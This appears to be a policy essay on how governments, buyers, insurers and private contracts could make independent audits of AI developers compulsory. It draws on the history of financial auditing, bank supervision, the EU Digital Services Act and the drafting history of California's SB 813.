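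Good auditing standards came after audits became compulsory in 1933. In 1938 investigators found that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had recorded about $19 million in goods and customer debts that did not exist. Its auditors had not inspected the warehouses, because accepted practice did not require it. The profession changed its rules the following year. This history is a good but incomplete answer to people who want AI auditing to mature before any law requires it. Compulsory audits exposed weaknesses that accountants then fixed, but accountants in 1933 could at least count cash and compare invoices, while AI evaluators have no comparably reliable way to test a model for dangerous goals.

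Congress was slower to check the auditors. At a Senate hearing in 1933, Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, a representative of New York's accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. Congress relied largely on auditors' conscience and the profession's own discipline until the Enron scandal almost 70 years later. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, another federal AI bill, seem to have learned from this. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that, under the bill, a government watchdog would report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

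Banks accept close supervision in return for a charter, which they need to operate, and for deposit insurance and the ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Government examiners can see almost everything, and the largest banks have teams assigned to them permanently. Banks can't choose their examiners, although their fees pay for much of the work. Even so, supervisors sometimes fail to use their powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its staff had not acted forcefully enough.

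AI companies don't need a charter to train a model, and the government gives them no equivalent of deposit insurance. The Illinois bill contains a weak version of a charter requirement. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The state doesn't judge the model's safety before accepting the statement, but legislators could later add conditions to this registration more easily than they could create a new licensing system.

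Investors and depositors lose money directly when a company's books are wrong, so they want financial audits. An AI audit would mostly protect people with no stake in the company. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points to a closer and more recent precedent, the European Union's Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, largely for the benefit of their users and society.

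### Routes short of a general duty

Governments can require audits of the companies they buy from without passing a law for the whole industry. Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies have long had to hire accredited outside assessors to check their security. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California has been tightening its requirements for AI vendors that want state contracts. A contract condition is easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than a law that applies to everyone. But it binds only companies that want the contract, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government buyer may prefer fewer limits.

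Insurers could require inspections too. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and had a direct financial reason to find the faulty ones. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but insurers have little history from which to price an AI catastrophe. Insurance seems more promising for smaller, more frequent losses, such as the cost of an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. Legislators could require developers to carry insurance up to a fixed amount and let insurers decide what to check.

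Another option is to protect companies from lawsuits if they submit to audits. SB 813 originally proposed this, but legislators weakened the proposal step by step. The table draws on the committee analyses and on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's successive official summaries.

| Version of SB 813 | Who would assess the AI system | What a developer would gain if someone sued |
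|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Private bodies that the attorney general designates | A defense to the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| A later draft | The same | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
| Committee amendments, July 2026 | Auditors who apply a state commission's standards | The audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
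| Final law, September 2026 | Verification organizations that a state agency designates | Nothing, according to the official summary |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the first version of the bill because a company with immunity has less reason to be careful, and the people it injures bear the loss. The committee also noted that the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill.

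The July version is the best balanced of the four. A careful company would have useful evidence to show a jury, and an injured person could still argue that the audit was poor or had missed the relevant danger. The final law gives companies less incentive to volunteer for an assessment, since they gain little beyond a better reputation.

Private contracts can also make audits compulsory, as the Bangladesh Accord did for factory inspections. On a much larger scale, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require businesses that accept cards to meet a common security standard, and the biggest businesses need a formal assessment every year. No general law requires this of most American businesses, but a business that refuses can be charged fees or lose the ability to take cards.

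AI developers similarly depend on cloud companies for computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could require audits in their contracts with developers, but they also build their own models and have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI, so they are poorly placed to judge. A group of large customers, such as banks or hospitals, would have fewer conflicts of interest. If they all used the same contract terms, a developer could satisfy them with one audit and would find it harder to play them off against each other.
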